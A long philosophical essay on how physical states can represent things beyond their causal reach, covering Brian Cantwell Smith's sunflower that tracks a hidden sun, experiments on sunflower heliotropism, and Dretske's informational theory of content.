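# How physical systems represent things beyond their causal reach

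## How can a physical state be about something that does not act on it?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about the Pharaohs has it, and so do a hope for rain, a street map and the sentence "the shop is closed". Despite its name, it is not specific to intentions. An intention to buy milk is about milk, but so is a memory of milk or a dislike of it. Philosophers have worked on intentionality for a century and a half, largely because it is hard to see how it fits with physics.

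Ordinary acts of reference raise this problem, and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (2009) gives several examples in *God, Approximately*. People can refer to the Pharaohs of Egypt, who died thousands of years ago, and to the first woman to become president of the United States, who has not yet taken office. They can refer specifically to the patch of paint flaking off a ceiling in a Calcutta clinic, exactly two centimetres in from one corner. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, but nobody has to wait that long to describe the temperature of the sun's surface. People can even talk sensibly about what does not exist, such as the situation Americans would be in if they elected presidents by simple popular majority.

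### What physics allows

Physical influence is far more restricted than this. It is local, which means that heat, light or a nerve impulse must cross the places between one location and another, and an event can affect a later time only through the moments in between. Influence also often weakens on the way. Light from a lamp spreads over a growing area, so at twice the distance each patch of wall receives a quarter as much. Some quantum phenomena at very small scales appear to be non-local. Smith calls this a nagging issue but holds that locality still dominates at the scale of people and words.

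No influence or signal travels faster than light, so, as Einstein Online's *light-cone* entry explains, all other events can be sorted into those that could influence a given event, those it could influence, and those that could do neither. If a woman on Earth snaps her fingers at noon, everything that could have affected the snap lies in a region of space and time that narrows towards it from the past. Everything the snap could affect lies in another region, which widens into the future. On a diagram with time running upwards, the two regions look like cones that meet at a point, and together they make up the event's light cone. A solar flare at 11:50 is inside the cone because its light reached her at about 11:58, but one at 11:58 is outside, since its light will not arrive until about 12:06. According to Einstein Online's *Spacetime*, all inertial observers, meaning those who move without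 accelerating, agree on which events could influence which.

If the woman wonders at noon whether the sun is flaring at that moment, she is thinking about something that cannot have affected her yet. But the light cone is only an outer limit on causal influence, and most of the puzzling cases fall inside it. A Pharaoh's breakfast has had plenty of time to affect the present, but any difference it still makes to the air in a modern room is much too faint and scrambled to steer a conversation about it. Next year's election cannot influence today's events, though they can influence it. Only what is acting on a thinker's body now and what earlier contact has left inside her can shape her current state.

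One reply is that the sun does act on us, and that people once dealt with the Pharaohs. Smith answers that sunlight striking the skin and the eye doesn't explain how anyone can think that it comes from the sun. The reply about the Pharaohs relies on persisting individuals and on societies that hand things down, and Smith doubts that anyone can explain those without mentioning people's capacity to think about things. The reply still has some merit, because many thoughts do have a causal history that leads back to their objects, and some of the best-known theories start from that history. Those theories must then explain why a thought is about the object at the far end of that history and not about something nearer along the way.

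A physical state can be about something that does not act on it without breaking any law of nature. A thought about the sun sends nothing to the sun, so no signal has to travel faster than light, and Smith insists that reference needs no "spooky metaphysics". The problem is to explain what connects a thought with its object, since in many cases no signal does.

### Brentano and the project of naturalising

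The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). In passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry, Brentano held that every mental phenomenon is directed towards an object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something. He added that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this.

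In 1911 Brentano wondered whether thinking of something is a relation at all. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, and the same is true of a cause and its effect. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist, which is why a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes. Brentano suggested the term "quasi-relational".

Beliefs about objects that do exist are also puzzling. The same entry imagines Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist but has never seen him in person. Her belief is a state inside her, yet it also seems essential to the belief that it is about Jospin, who may be very far away. The puzzle is how a fact about Ava's internal state can depend on her relation to a man she has never met.

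Many later philosophers have accepted Brentano's description but rejected his claim about physical phenomena. If people are entirely physical, then some physical things have intentionality, and there ought to be an account of how. Philosophers call the search for one "naturalising" intentionality. Its main rule is that the explanation may not rely on meaning, reference or understanding, since saying that a thought is about dogs because it means dogs explains nothing. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* quotes Jerry Fodor, a leading figure in the project, on this idea: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." A few philosophers, the eliminative materialists, instead deny that beliefs and desires are real.

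### Some working vocabulary

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Most of the literature treats having intentionality as the same thing as having representations. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* (Schlicht, 2018) is one of the papers that separate them. In Schlicht's view, whole organisms are directed at things, and only some organisms have inner states that represent.

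Every representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as ink on a page or a pattern of activity in nerve cells. The content is what it represents. Egan illustrates the distinction with an adding machine. Suppose that physical states *p*₁ and *p*₂ together always cause the machine to enter state *p*₃. One mapping takes these physical states to symbols, say the numerals "2", "3" and "5". Another takes the symbols to the numbers 2, 3 and 5. The machine counts as an adder if states mapped to *n* and *m* always lead to the state mapped to *n* + *m*. Only the physical states cause changes in the machine, but without the numbers there would be no reason to call it an adder.

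When someone sees a chair across the room, light from the chair strikes the retina, and cells there begin to fire. The light on the retina is a proximal cause of the firing because it is at the system's surface, and the chair is a distal cause because it lies further out. People evidently see the chair as a solid thing at a distance, since otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out, they would not try to walk over and sit on it.

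Intentionality can also be original or derived. The sign "%" means percent, and a red octagon at a crossroads means stop, because people use them that way. Their intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on someone else's interpretation or purposes. The usual reason for thinking that the mind is different, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, is that people could think about percentages, or about how to get through a crossroads, before there was any convention for marking either. Thoughts would then have original intentionality, which does not depend on an outside interpreter. A regress argument also supports this view. If every meaningful state got its meaning from an interpreter's thoughts, those thoughts would need an interpreter too, and so on without end. Daniel Dennett nevertheless rejects a sharp line between the two kinds,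 arguing that natural selection produced so-called original intentionality.

### Five tests

We can test a theory of the form "state *R* represents *X* because *R* stands in a certain relation to *X*" with five questions.

Beliefs can be false and perceptions can mislead, so a theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state represents something as being so when it is not. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person in prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, who reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is, but her visual states still vary with its position just as reliably as anyone else's. If representation were only correlation, she would be making no mistake about where the object is.

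The best-known difficulty for causal theories is the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state with several kinds of cause means just one of them, so that the others can produce errors. *Mental Representation* (Martínez 2025) introduces it with a toy theory that nobody has held, on which a representation has the content *C* if and only if *C* causes it. Suppose that dogs normally cause a certain state, and that a fox in the distance causes it once. Distant foxes are then among the state's causes, so on the toy theory its content becomes "dog or distant fox", the kind of disjunction that gives the problem its name. The fox makes that content true, whereas we would like to say that the state means "dog" and is false this time. The same thing happens with every other candidate for a mistake.

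A theory of content must also explain why a state is about a dog rather than the pattern the dog produces on the retina. A dog affects the brain only through the retina, so a certain retinal pattern precedes the state each time someone sees a dog, and it is a closer cause than the dog is. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* shows that this problem differs from the one about foxes, because dog and fox are rival causes at the same stage of the process, whereas dog and retinal pattern are successive stages of a single process. The paper examines eight theories that fix content purely by probabilities among a state and its possible causes, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some solve the fox problem and others solve the retina problem, but none solves both.

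It can be unclear exactly what a physical state represents. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond when a brighter patch lies next to a darker one at a particular angle. Baker and colleagues note that such a cell could equally well represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture. If a theory doesn't determine which of these the cell represents, it will also have trouble accounting for error. When a painted stripe sets the cell off, the cell is right if it represents an edge in the image but wrong if it represents a boundary between two objects.

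Someone can have beliefs about tree spirits even though tree spirits don't exist and so have never caused a belief. According to Martínez, it is widely agreed that a theory of representation must allow for nonexistent objects, error and distal content. Thoughts about the past, the future and things behind walls pose a milder version of the same problem, since their objects may be real but have no present effect on the thinker.

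A state's content may not help to explain what the system does. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if she had sung nonsense. Most people assume that beliefs are different, and that a man runs for the door partly because his belief is about a fire. The adding machine shows why this assumption needs defending. If the vehicles alone cause behavior, the content of the man's belief may have no more effect on what he does than the meaning of the soprano's words has on the glass.

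This last test is the most contested. Egan argues that a computational theory of vision, for example, can explain an animal's success without mentioning what the animal's inner states are about, and that talk of content is a gloss, useful for relating the theory to the ability it explains. In other cases there may be no inner representation. A fielder might catch a ball by computing where it will land, or he might run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity. Martínez reports that computations and representations play no meaningful role in explaining the second kind of catch.

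### The families of theory

Any full theory of representation must explain what makes a state a representation and why it has one content rather than another. Causal theories of content have no agreed solution to the disjunction problem, and the rival approaches start from quite different assumptions.

- Informational theories tie a state's content to what it reliably carries information about, in the way that smoke carries information about fire.
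- Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory ranks a state's causes, so that foxes can trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
- Teleosemantics makes content depend on what a state, or the mechanisms that make or use it, were selected to do.
- Structural theories look for a match between the relations among inner states and the relations among the things they represent, as with a map.
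- Signalling theories derive meaning from the stable habits that senders and receivers of signals develop together.
- Theories of reference through other speakers let a word refer to something its user has never met, because she took the word over from people whose use of it leads back to that thing.
- Smith's own account starts from the way a system can stay in step with something while out of contact with it.
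- Pragmatic theories such as Egan's treat vehicles as real and let the choice of content depend partly on what a scientist wants to explain.
- Phenomenal theories make conscious experience the source of intentionality.
- Enactivist theories explain much of perception and action by an organism's bodily engagement with its surroundings, without inner representations.

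## A sunflower that follows a hidden sun: coordination without contact

Smith gave the fullest version of his account in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), a book of metaphysics that grew out of his attempts to say what computation is, and a shorter version in *God, Approximately*. He thinks that aboutness begins in systems that stay coordinated with something that has stopped acting on them, where the coordination matters to the system. He starts from cases where the causal link between a state and its object is missing, which are a problem for the many theories of representation that start from that link. His main example is an imaginary sunflower that keeps following the sun while it is hidden.

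### Too faint, blocked, or too late

A system's effective reach is everything that can now physically drive it, or that it can drive, in a specific way. Something may lie beyond that reach because its influence is too weak, an obstacle blocks it, or it has not had time to arrive.

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. A surface facing the sun receives about 1,360/*r*² watts per square metre, where *r* is its distance from the sun in multiples of the Earth's distance. That comes to 1,360 watts just above the Earth's atmosphere, 50 at Jupiter (*r* = 5.2) and 1.5 at Neptune (*r* = 30). At Proxima Centauri, the nearest other star, *r* is about 268,000 and the surface would receive about 0.00000002 watts.

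The formula never reaches zero, so it sets no limit on how far the sun's influence reaches. Whether the remaining light can drive anything depends on what receives it. Near Proxima Centauri, a person could still see the sun as a bright star, but it would be more than a hundred thousand times fainter than a full moon and much too faint to steer a growing plant. Causal dissipation is a convenient name for the weakening of an influence over distance, time and intermediate steps until it can no longer drive a specific response. An influence that passes through many steps also mixes with others and carries less and less information about its source.

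An obstacle can block even a strong influence. A flower in the shade of a redwood still receives light scattered by the sky, but that light comes from many directions and is a poor guide to where the sun is. In *Computational Reflections*, an undated manuscript, Smith points out that no barrier can block reference in this way. A computer simulating traffic problems in Bangalore would go on doing so inside a lead vault. The vault would keep out new data, which might make the simulation less accurate, but it would still be a simulation of Bangalore.

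The light cone rules out some influences altogether, however sensitive the flower and however clear the sky. A lens can compensate for faint light, and someone can cut down a redwood that blocks the sun, but if the light is still on its way, the flower can only wait. Smith treats these limits as one when he describes thought as escaping "the 1/r² envelope" of physical engagement. The distinction matters because his plant copes with an obstacle that comes and goes, and its method may not work against the other limits.

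### Slop

Smith thinks the looseness of the physical world makes representation both necessary and possible. *The middle distance* (Keer, 2019) quotes the passage where Smith introduces "flex or slop", the slack that lets some parts of the world move without much effect on others. A band can play loud jazz in Helsinki without disturbing Trappist monks in Montana. A moth can fly off using little energy, since it has to rearrange only a tiny fraction of the world's mass.

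To show what slop contributes, Smith imagines one world with too little of it and another with too much. The first consists entirely of interlocked gears that never slip, so turning one turns all the others. The position of each gear would be a perfect guide to the position of every other, but no gear could be wrong, because none could fall out of step. Nor could one part of that world change its arrangement while the rest stayed as it was. The second world consists of particles that drift through a void and never interact. Each is free to move, but its movements have no connection with anything elsewhere. Representation needs conditions between these extremes, in a region Smith calls "the middle distance".

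Smith says that things in the actual world are only weakly correlated, so a creature can't always use what is pressing on its surface to tell what is happening behind a rock or back at home. But because its insides are also only loosely tied to everything else, it can rearrange them with little effort and use the new arrangement to deal with what is behind the rock.

Slop is a matter of degree. Smith notes that in many physical systems a tiny change in starting conditions can have major consequences at another place or time, so the Helsinki concert might conceivably alter next month's weather in Montana. Even so, the monks could not learn from the weather what the band had played. The slop that matters here is the absence of specific influence, which is compatible with a great deal of unspecific influence.

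### The super-sunflower

Smith imagines a species of sunflower that evolved among large redwoods in California. He supposes that ordinary sunflowers turn with the sun, stop or droop when it goes behind a tree, and need time to reorient when it comes out again. The imagined super-sunflowers keep turning in the shade at about a quarter of a degree a minute, which is the sun's average apparent rate (360 degrees in 1,440 minutes).

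Suppose a tree hides the sun for two hours. The sun moves 0.25 degrees a minute, so it moves 30 degrees in that time. An ordinary flower that stopped turning when the light disappeared is now 30 degrees behind. A super-sunflower with a slightly fast internal rate of 0.26 degrees a minute has turned 31.2 degrees and is 1.2 degrees ahead. In general, a flower that starts in line with the sun and turns at *w* degrees a minute will be off by |*w* − 0.25| × *t* degrees after *t* minutes.

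The super-sunflower's advantage is modest. A flat surface tilted away from the light by an angle *a* catches cos *a* times the light it would catch face on. When the sun comes out, the ordinary flower misses about 13 per cent of the direct light, and the super-sunflower misses about 0.02 per cent. If flowers can turn at most one degree a minute, the ordinary one needs 40 minutes to catch up with the moving sun, while the super-sunflower only needs to pause for about five.

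Smith calls this behaviour "non-effective tracking" and describes it as "the forerunner of semantics". He adds the condition that the coordination must be in some way essential to the system's existence or well-being.

Shade also makes a new kind of error possible. In full sun, light steers the flower, and any delay in its turning is like a thermometer's lag. In the shade, separate processes determine where the flower points and where the sun is. *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (Toribio 1999) quotes Smith's remark that nothing guarantees that the flower's mechanism will "mimic perfectly the distal regularity" with which it is supposed to stay aligned.

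A mismatch between the flower's heading and the sun's direction counts as an error because facing the sun is good for the flower. A boulder next to the flower may also face away from the sun, but it makes no error, because nothing depends on which way it faces. Smith believes that every intentional system is subject to norms like this, by which some outcomes are better than others. He reports that scientists most often treat evolutionary survival as the underlying norm. Survival may be enough for a sunflower, but Smith doubts that it can account for justice or curiosity.

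A system can also err while in full contact with an object. Baker and colleagues describe a woman in prism glasses who reaches the wrong way while light from the object is entering her eyes. Smith could reply that only the light touches her, and that the object is at a distance even in ordinary vision. But if so, shade is one case of a more general condition for error, that something besides the object helps determine the system's state.

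### A count of ones and a copy of a file

Smith takes two real examples from computing. In one, a computer stores a 32-bit word, which is a string of 32 ones and zeros, together with a check code, which is a 6-bit count of the ones in the word. The count needs six bits because it can take 33 values, from 0 to 32, and five bits can distinguish only 32. If the word has 19 ones, the check code is 010011. When the computer later reads the word, it counts the ones again and compares the result with the code.

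If a cosmic ray flips a single bit of the word, the count changes by one and the check catches it. The check also catches any other odd number of flips. It misses every error that turns equal numbers of ones into zeros and zeros into ones. There are 496 ways to flip two bits in a 32-bit word. This word has 19 ones and 13 zeros, so 19 × 13 = 247 of those ways leave the count unchanged, and the check misses just under half of all double errors. It can also raise a false alarm if a cosmic ray strikes the check code and leaves the word intact.

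The code is useless if it drifts at random. Smith makes the less obvious point that it is equally useless if it always changes with the word, because then there could never be a mismatch. The code has to match the word while remaining physically independent of it. A mismatch is usually taken to mean that the word is wrong, whereas in the sunflower's case the error lies in the flower, not the sun it is meant to follow. The code records what the word was when it was stored, and the computer checks the current word against that record.

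A file cache is a copy of data that a computer keeps nearby because the original is slow to reach. The copy has to resemble the original, but it can't share all the original's properties, or it would be just as slow. Suppose fetching the original takes 100 milliseconds and reading the copy takes one. A computer that checked every reading against the original would save no time, but if it never checked, it might go on showing last week's prices. Practical caches therefore use the copy for a while without contacting the original, then check again.

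Smith finds that in all his examples, two things begin in contact, separate in a way that preserves some long-distance coordination, and eventually reconnect. Keer reports that Smith accepts these systems are too simple to have much genuine content. They are about one step up from the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes and is always in contact with what it measures.

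### From tracking to registration

The further step is what Smith calls registration. To register something is to make sense of it, or to take the world as being a certain way. On Toribio's reading, registration requires a separation between two regions of the world and an unequal division of responsibility between them. The super-sunflower has a simple form of both. The sun moves as it would have moved anyway, so the flower has to make all the adjustments that keep the two aligned. Smith traces reasoning and representation back to this extra burden in a passage quoted by Holliday in *New Philosophy for a New Millennium*, a set of notes from 2000 to 2005.

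The flower does not stabilise the sun as an object. Smith considers doing so a substantial achievement, because physics does not supply objects ready-made. He describes an old redwood with younger trees growing from its roots, ranging from shoots to large trees. The biology doesn't require deciding how many trees there are, but buying the trees or cutting one down does. Smith concludes that objects are roughly whatever we manage to keep track of and refer to while out of contact with them.

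A system can also register something without picking it out as an object. According to Holliday, Smith's example is the Count of Monte Cristo, who registers the sea when he is thrown into it in a sack but doesn't pick it out as an individual thing.

In a passage that Keer quotes, Smith says that simple trackers "compensate" for separation but "do not yet exploit" it. Keer found no concrete example of what exploiting it would involve. A reader of her post suggested the case of someone who sees fish in a stream, goes home for a rod and a net, asks a friend to heat a pan, and comes back to catch the fish. Each step makes sense only if something in the stream stays the same while nobody is looking. David Chapman, another reader who knows the book, thought the example was right. The super-sunflower does nothing comparable, and would behave exactly the same if a different sun came out from behind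 the tree.

### Standing in for what is absent

John Haugeland's essay "Representational Genera" (1991) reaches a similar starting point with much less metaphysics. Haugeland considers systems that have to adjust their behaviour to features of their surroundings. If a system can detect those features whenever it needs to adjust, as a plant does when its leaves follow the sun, it does not need to represent them. If the features are not reliably present, something else can stand in for them and guide the behaviour. Haugeland counts the stand-in as a representation if it belongs to a general scheme in which a range of possible states systematically stands for a range of possible contents.

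On this view an ordinary sunflower represents nothing, and a super-sunflower is a borderline case. Something inside it guides its turning when the light is gone, and its different headings correspond to different positions of the sun, which is at least the beginning of a scheme. But the flower's states cover only that one quantity, whereas a map-maker can use the conventions of mapping to show a town that nobody has built. Haugeland is less demanding than Smith in another way, since he takes the system and the features around it for granted and asks only how the system comes to represent those features.

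Rick Grush, in a review quoted in Keer's newsletter *September 2019* (2019), thinks representation requires more control than the super-sunflower has. He can think about the St. Louis Arch while sitting in a hot tub in southern California. In his view, cognitive agents can selectively disconnect from their surroundings and use an inner model to work out what would happen if they acted. Shade disconnects the super-sunflower whether or not that is useful, and the flower can't run its mechanism ahead to find where the sun will be at four o'clock. Animals that find their way home using an inner record of their route are better candidates for representation.

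It is also unclear whether the super-sunflower has a stand-in for the sun at all. A wheel keeps spinning after a push, but nobody would say that anything in the wheel stands for the hand that pushed it. The flower's movement in the shade could likewise be just an after-effect of its last contact with the light. Smith's description doesn't settle whether it is, but biologists have investigated what real sunflowers do.

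### What real sunflowers do in the dark

Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west during the day and swing back at night to face east before dawn. In *Circadian regulation of sunflower heliotropism, floral orientation, and pollinator visits*, Atamian, Creux and colleagues (2016) investigated what drives the night movement, when there is no sun to follow. They suspected a circadian clock, an internal rhythm with a period of about 24 hours. The alternative was something like an hourglass, which would start at nightfall and run at a fixed pace.

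The plants turned back faster in the eight-hour nights of midsummer than in the twelve-hour nights of autumn, and in both seasons they faced fully east just before dawn. An hourglass would take equally long every night. The researchers also moved potted plants from a field into a chamber with fixed overhead lights that never went off. For several days the plants kept leaning west during what would have been the day and east during what would have been the night, though the swings gradually shrank. This measurement came from only three plants, but it fits the other results.

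In another chamber, four blue lamps came on one after another to imitate the sun's path. On a 24-hour cycle, the plants leaned furthest west at dusk and turned back towards the east throughout the dark period. When the researchers stretched the cycle to 30 hours, the westward lean no longer peaked at dusk, and the movement at night became erratic. The normal pattern returned when the cycle went back to 24 hours. The plants on the 30-hour cycle are a real counterpart of Smith's flower with the wrong internal rate, because their rhythm no longer matched that of the lamps.

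The stem bends because its two sides grow at different rates, the east side faster by day and the west side faster at night. Dwarf plants that lack the growth hormone gibberellin did not visibly track the sun until they were given the hormone. Turning therefore depends on growth, which the plant's clock regulates throughout the night.

The turning also benefits the plant. The researchers rotated some pots every evening, so that the plants' own growth overnight left them facing west at dawn. These plants had 7.5 per cent less dry mass and 11 per cent less leaf area than control plants turned through a full circle. The turning therefore meets Smith's condition that coordination should matter to the system.

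A real sunflower still differs from the imaginary one. At night it turns back towards the place where light will next appear, which prepares it for renewed contact, instead of following the sun below the horizon. The westward lean under constant light is closer to what Smith had in mind, because no moving light was guiding it. Mature sunflowers stop tracking the sun and face east permanently. In the early morning, pollinators visited these heads five times as often as heads that the researchers had turned west, partly because the sun had warmed the east-facing ones.

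### Does the clock represent the sun?

A sceptic could say that the flower and the sun merely share a cause. The sun appears to cross the sky because the Earth rotates, and the plant has a 24-hour clock because its ancestors lived on the same rotating Earth. Two wall clocks in different cities also agree without contact, and neither is about the other.

The experiments give a partial answer. Atamian and colleagues changed only the light, while the Earth turned as usual, and the plants' movements changed with it. If a shared cause fully explained the coordination, changing the light should have made no difference. The influence also runs one way, from the sun's light to the plant, whereas neither wall clock corrects the other. The flower's connection with something outside it therefore depends at least as much on regularly renewed contact as on its ability to keep going between contacts.

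But the same experiments make it harder to say that the flower's state is about the sun. Four blue lamps successfully replaced the sun, and the plant was equally coordinated with the lamps, with the brightest direction, and with blue light from one side. The pattern of contact and separation doesn't determine which of these is the content. The content may well be the sun because facing the sun helped sunflowers grow, but then benefit determines the content, and the account has become a kind of teleosemantics.

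Another objection is that past contact with the sun explains the super-sunflower's tracking through ordinary causes alone. The plant's present heading is its heading when the sun was hidden, plus its rate of turning multiplied by the time since then. The morning's sunlight set the starting heading, and in Smith's story evolution produced the right rate over many generations of contact with the sun.

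That is true, and it is consistent with Smith's claim in *Computational Reflections* that truth and reference can never be *entirely* a matter of local or effective relations. The two flowers in the shade illustrate why contact is not enough. Both received the same light that morning. After two hours, the ordinary flower points to where the sun was, and the super-sunflower points almost exactly to where the sun is. Their different ancestries explain this difference. But when we call the super-sunflower 1.2 degrees off, we are comparing it with the sun's present position, which has had no effect on it, rather than with the past positions that did.

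The sunflower example is less helpful when contact never resumes, as when a historian thinks about a Pharaoh's breakfast. Smith replies by extending the system beyond the individual. According to Holliday, he holds that documents, instruments, institutions and other people all help keep us directed at an object. A historian's beliefs plausibly stay in line with the past because other scholars and surviving records can correct them. But by Smith's own argument about the Pharaohs, such institutions presuppose people who can already think about things, and the sunflower example doesn't explain how people gained that ability.

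### Toribio's objection

Smith's larger aim is to explain how the world came to contain subjects and objects. He thinks a theory of intentionality begs the question if it starts with a thinker here and a tree there. Under his "principle of irreduction", no theoretical assumption should have a privileged place from the outset. In his picture, the world at bottom is a flux with no ready-made individuals. Part of this flux, the "s-region", becomes able to stay coordinated with another part, the "o-region". Through that process, the s-region eventually becomes a subject and the o-region an object.

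Toribio objects that these terms bring back the distinction they were meant to explain. Smith presents them as temporary, but she finds that he uses them until the last chapter, and that even there it is unclear whether he has managed without them. She compares the objects in Smith's flux to attractors, the stable patterns into which a dynamical system can settle. A theorist can identify an attractor only after choosing which quantities to measure, and Smith's own principle forbids him to choose them in advance. She adds that he says very little about how the interaction between the two regions produces one structured world rather than another.

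Smith could reply that the labels are retrospective, as when a historian speaks of "the site of Chicago" before there was a city. An s-region would at first be just a patch of the flux, and would be called an s-region only because of its later behaviour. Holliday stresses that, for Smith, the arrangements that maintain coordination arise from the links between the two regions, not from a subject that was already there, which would be circular. Smith's principle also allows assumptions, provided that the theorist can say where they came from and what their drawbacks are.

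This deals with the labels better than with the rest of Smith's vocabulary. He says that the s-region takes responsibility and compensates for separation, and it is hard to see how a mere patch of flux could do either. The super-sunflower makes these descriptions plausible because it is a living plant with a boundary and a need for light, so it can do well or badly. We understand the example by assuming an individual with needs and a sun for it to face. Toribio's objection therefore succeeds against Smith's attempt to derive subjects and objects without assuming any. It is much weaker against a more modest theory that takes organisms and their needs for granted and explains how some organisms stay coordinated with things that are not currently acting on them.

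## A fuel gauge: representation as carried information

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from instruments that are still connected to what they track, unlike Smith's account, which starts from systems that have lost that contact. In a car's fuel gauge, a float in the tank alters an electric current, the current moves a needle, and the driver reads the needle to learn how much fuel is left. Dretske thought minds were built from this ordinary relation, in which one thing carries information about another. On his theory, a belief is an inner state that has acquired through learning the role of carrying a particular piece of information.

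### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske took the idea of information from the mathematical theory of communication, but that theory measures average amounts, and he wanted to know what a single signal conveys. His definition, as Dretske (1983) gives it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, is that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

*P*(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while *P*(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

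Here *s* is the thing at the source, *F* is some property of it, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. A needle at the halfway mark carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if, given that reading, the probability of fuel is 1. The second condition rules out anything the receiver could have been certain of without looking. Dretske illustrates *k* with chess: if someone already knows that a knight must be on one of two squares, learning that it is not on one also gives her the information that it is on the other.

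The probabilities must reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. If two neighbouring rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because it would read 72°F whatever the temperature next door. It carries information about its own room whether or not anyone reads it, as the project of naturalising intentionality requires.

A probability of 1 is a strict requirement, but Dretske had several reasons for it. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A knock might make it 0.91 likely that the visitor is a friend and 0.91 likely that the visitor is alone, but if these are independent, it is only 0.83 likely that both are true. The knock would carry each piece of information without carrying the two together. Dretske's "xerox principle" would also fail. It states that if *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* carries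 the information that *A*. With 0.91 at each step, the probability of *A* given *C* can fall below 0.9. Finally, he wanted information to be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

### Channel conditions

It may seem that no real gauge meets this standard, since a spring might weaken or corrosion might change the resistance of a wire. Dretske replies that we always judge a signal against a background of stable conditions, which he calls channel conditions, and give departures from them a probability of 0. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty when it contains air and dust, which are not the sort of thing we count. If we counted every conceivable fault as a real possibility, no instrument would carry any information.

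A doorbell's ring carries the information that someone is pressing the button, as long as the wiring is reliable. If the wires begin to short-circuit now and then, a fault that used to be irrelevant becomes a real possible cause of the ring. The ring then no longer carries that information, even when someone is pressing the button.

Dretske concedes that deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. He thinks our concept of knowledge has the same feature. That may be right about knowledge, but it is awkward for a theory in which information existed before anyone had purposes.

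Suppes raises a different objection in *Probability and information*. Geiger counters produce some false alarms and misses even when they are working well, and physicists have reported standard errors for their measurements since the nineteenth century. These errors have no identifiable cause that anyone could hold fixed. Dretske had written that a boiler attendant who reads the pressure gauge knows the pressure, but Suppes answers that the attendant could at most know the reading. Dretske could reply that a reading of "half" carries only the vaguer information that the tank is between 45 and 55 per cent full. This works if the errors have a firm upper limit, but if larger errors are rarer yet always possible, no useful range has a probability of exactly 1.

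### The bell, the button and the eardrum

Many events lie between a visitor's finger and a listener's experience of the bell, including the current in the wire and the vibration of the eardrum. By the xerox principle, the experience carries information about all of them, but the listener hears the bell rather than the current or the eardrum's vibration.

The Brains Blog's *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes Dretske's 1981 book to explain why we don't hear the button. Dretske argues that if the wires short-circuited, the experience would still carry information about the bell, but not about the button. Unlike its information about the bell, its information about the button therefore depends on the link between the two. Dretske says the experience gives the bell "primary representation". If the button were rusty and squeaked, we might hear that too, whether or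 not it was connected to anything.

The same test gives the wrong answer closer to the listener, because the experience's information about the bell depends in turn on the eardrum. Here Dretske appeals to perceptual constancy. A plate still looks round as you walk past it, although its retinal image changes from nearly a circle to a thin ellipse. He argues that the experience carries information about the plate and not the image, because the experience stays the same while the image changes.

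He also points out that information can reach a belief by many routes. Someone may come to believe that Elmer has died by seeing it happen, reading a newspaper or hearing it from a friend, and the belief does not show which. Information reaches a voltmeter's pointer by only one route, through the current and the magnetic field inside the instrument, so the pointer's position carries information about every stage. Dretske says this is why "voltmeters do not believe anything". Likewise, nothing in the behaviour of a fuel gauge's needle singles out the fuel rather than the current in the wire, and it is drivers who make it a gauge of fuel.

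In a comment on the same post, the philosopher Dan Ryder objects that constancy rules out only particular retinal images. The experience isn't a sign of any one image, but it may be a good sign that some image on a long list is present, and a slightly better sign of that than of the plate. Dretske can't forbid contents of the form "this or that or the other" either, because some concepts have that form, such as "jade", which covers two different minerals. Dretske later argued that the list keeps changing as a creature learns new ways to recognise a thing, so the thing itself is all that the state could have a constant function of indicating. Ryder answers that the only constant might be the creature's need, which different information could serve at different times.

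### How information fades along a chain

If every link in a chain is certain, the xerox principle lets information travel any distance without loss. Suppes thought real copying was nothing like this, and that we should expect "a decay of information" along the chain. Claude Shannon's theory of communication lets us calculate the decay.

The mutual information between two variables, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose that *X* affects *Z* only through *Y*. The data-processing inequality then states that

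*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Processing *Y* cannot increase the information it carries about *X*, but it can make that information easier to use. In a blog post on the inequality, Nottingham gives the example of encrypted text, from which someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original. Decryption adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the text readable.

Now imagine a line of messengers passing on the answer to a yes-or-no question, where each answer is equally likely at the start. Each messenger has a 0.1 chance of flipping the message. After *n* links, the message is wrong if the number of flips is odd, and the probability of that is

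*e* = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

The information left is 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits. This is about 0.53 bits after one link (*e* = 0.1), 0.08 bits after five (*e* = 0.34), and 0.01 bits after ten (*e* = 0.45, close to a coin toss). In a long chain, each further link removes about 36 per cent of what is left. On Dretske's definition, the information is already lost at the first link, because the first messenger makes the original answer only 0.9 probable.

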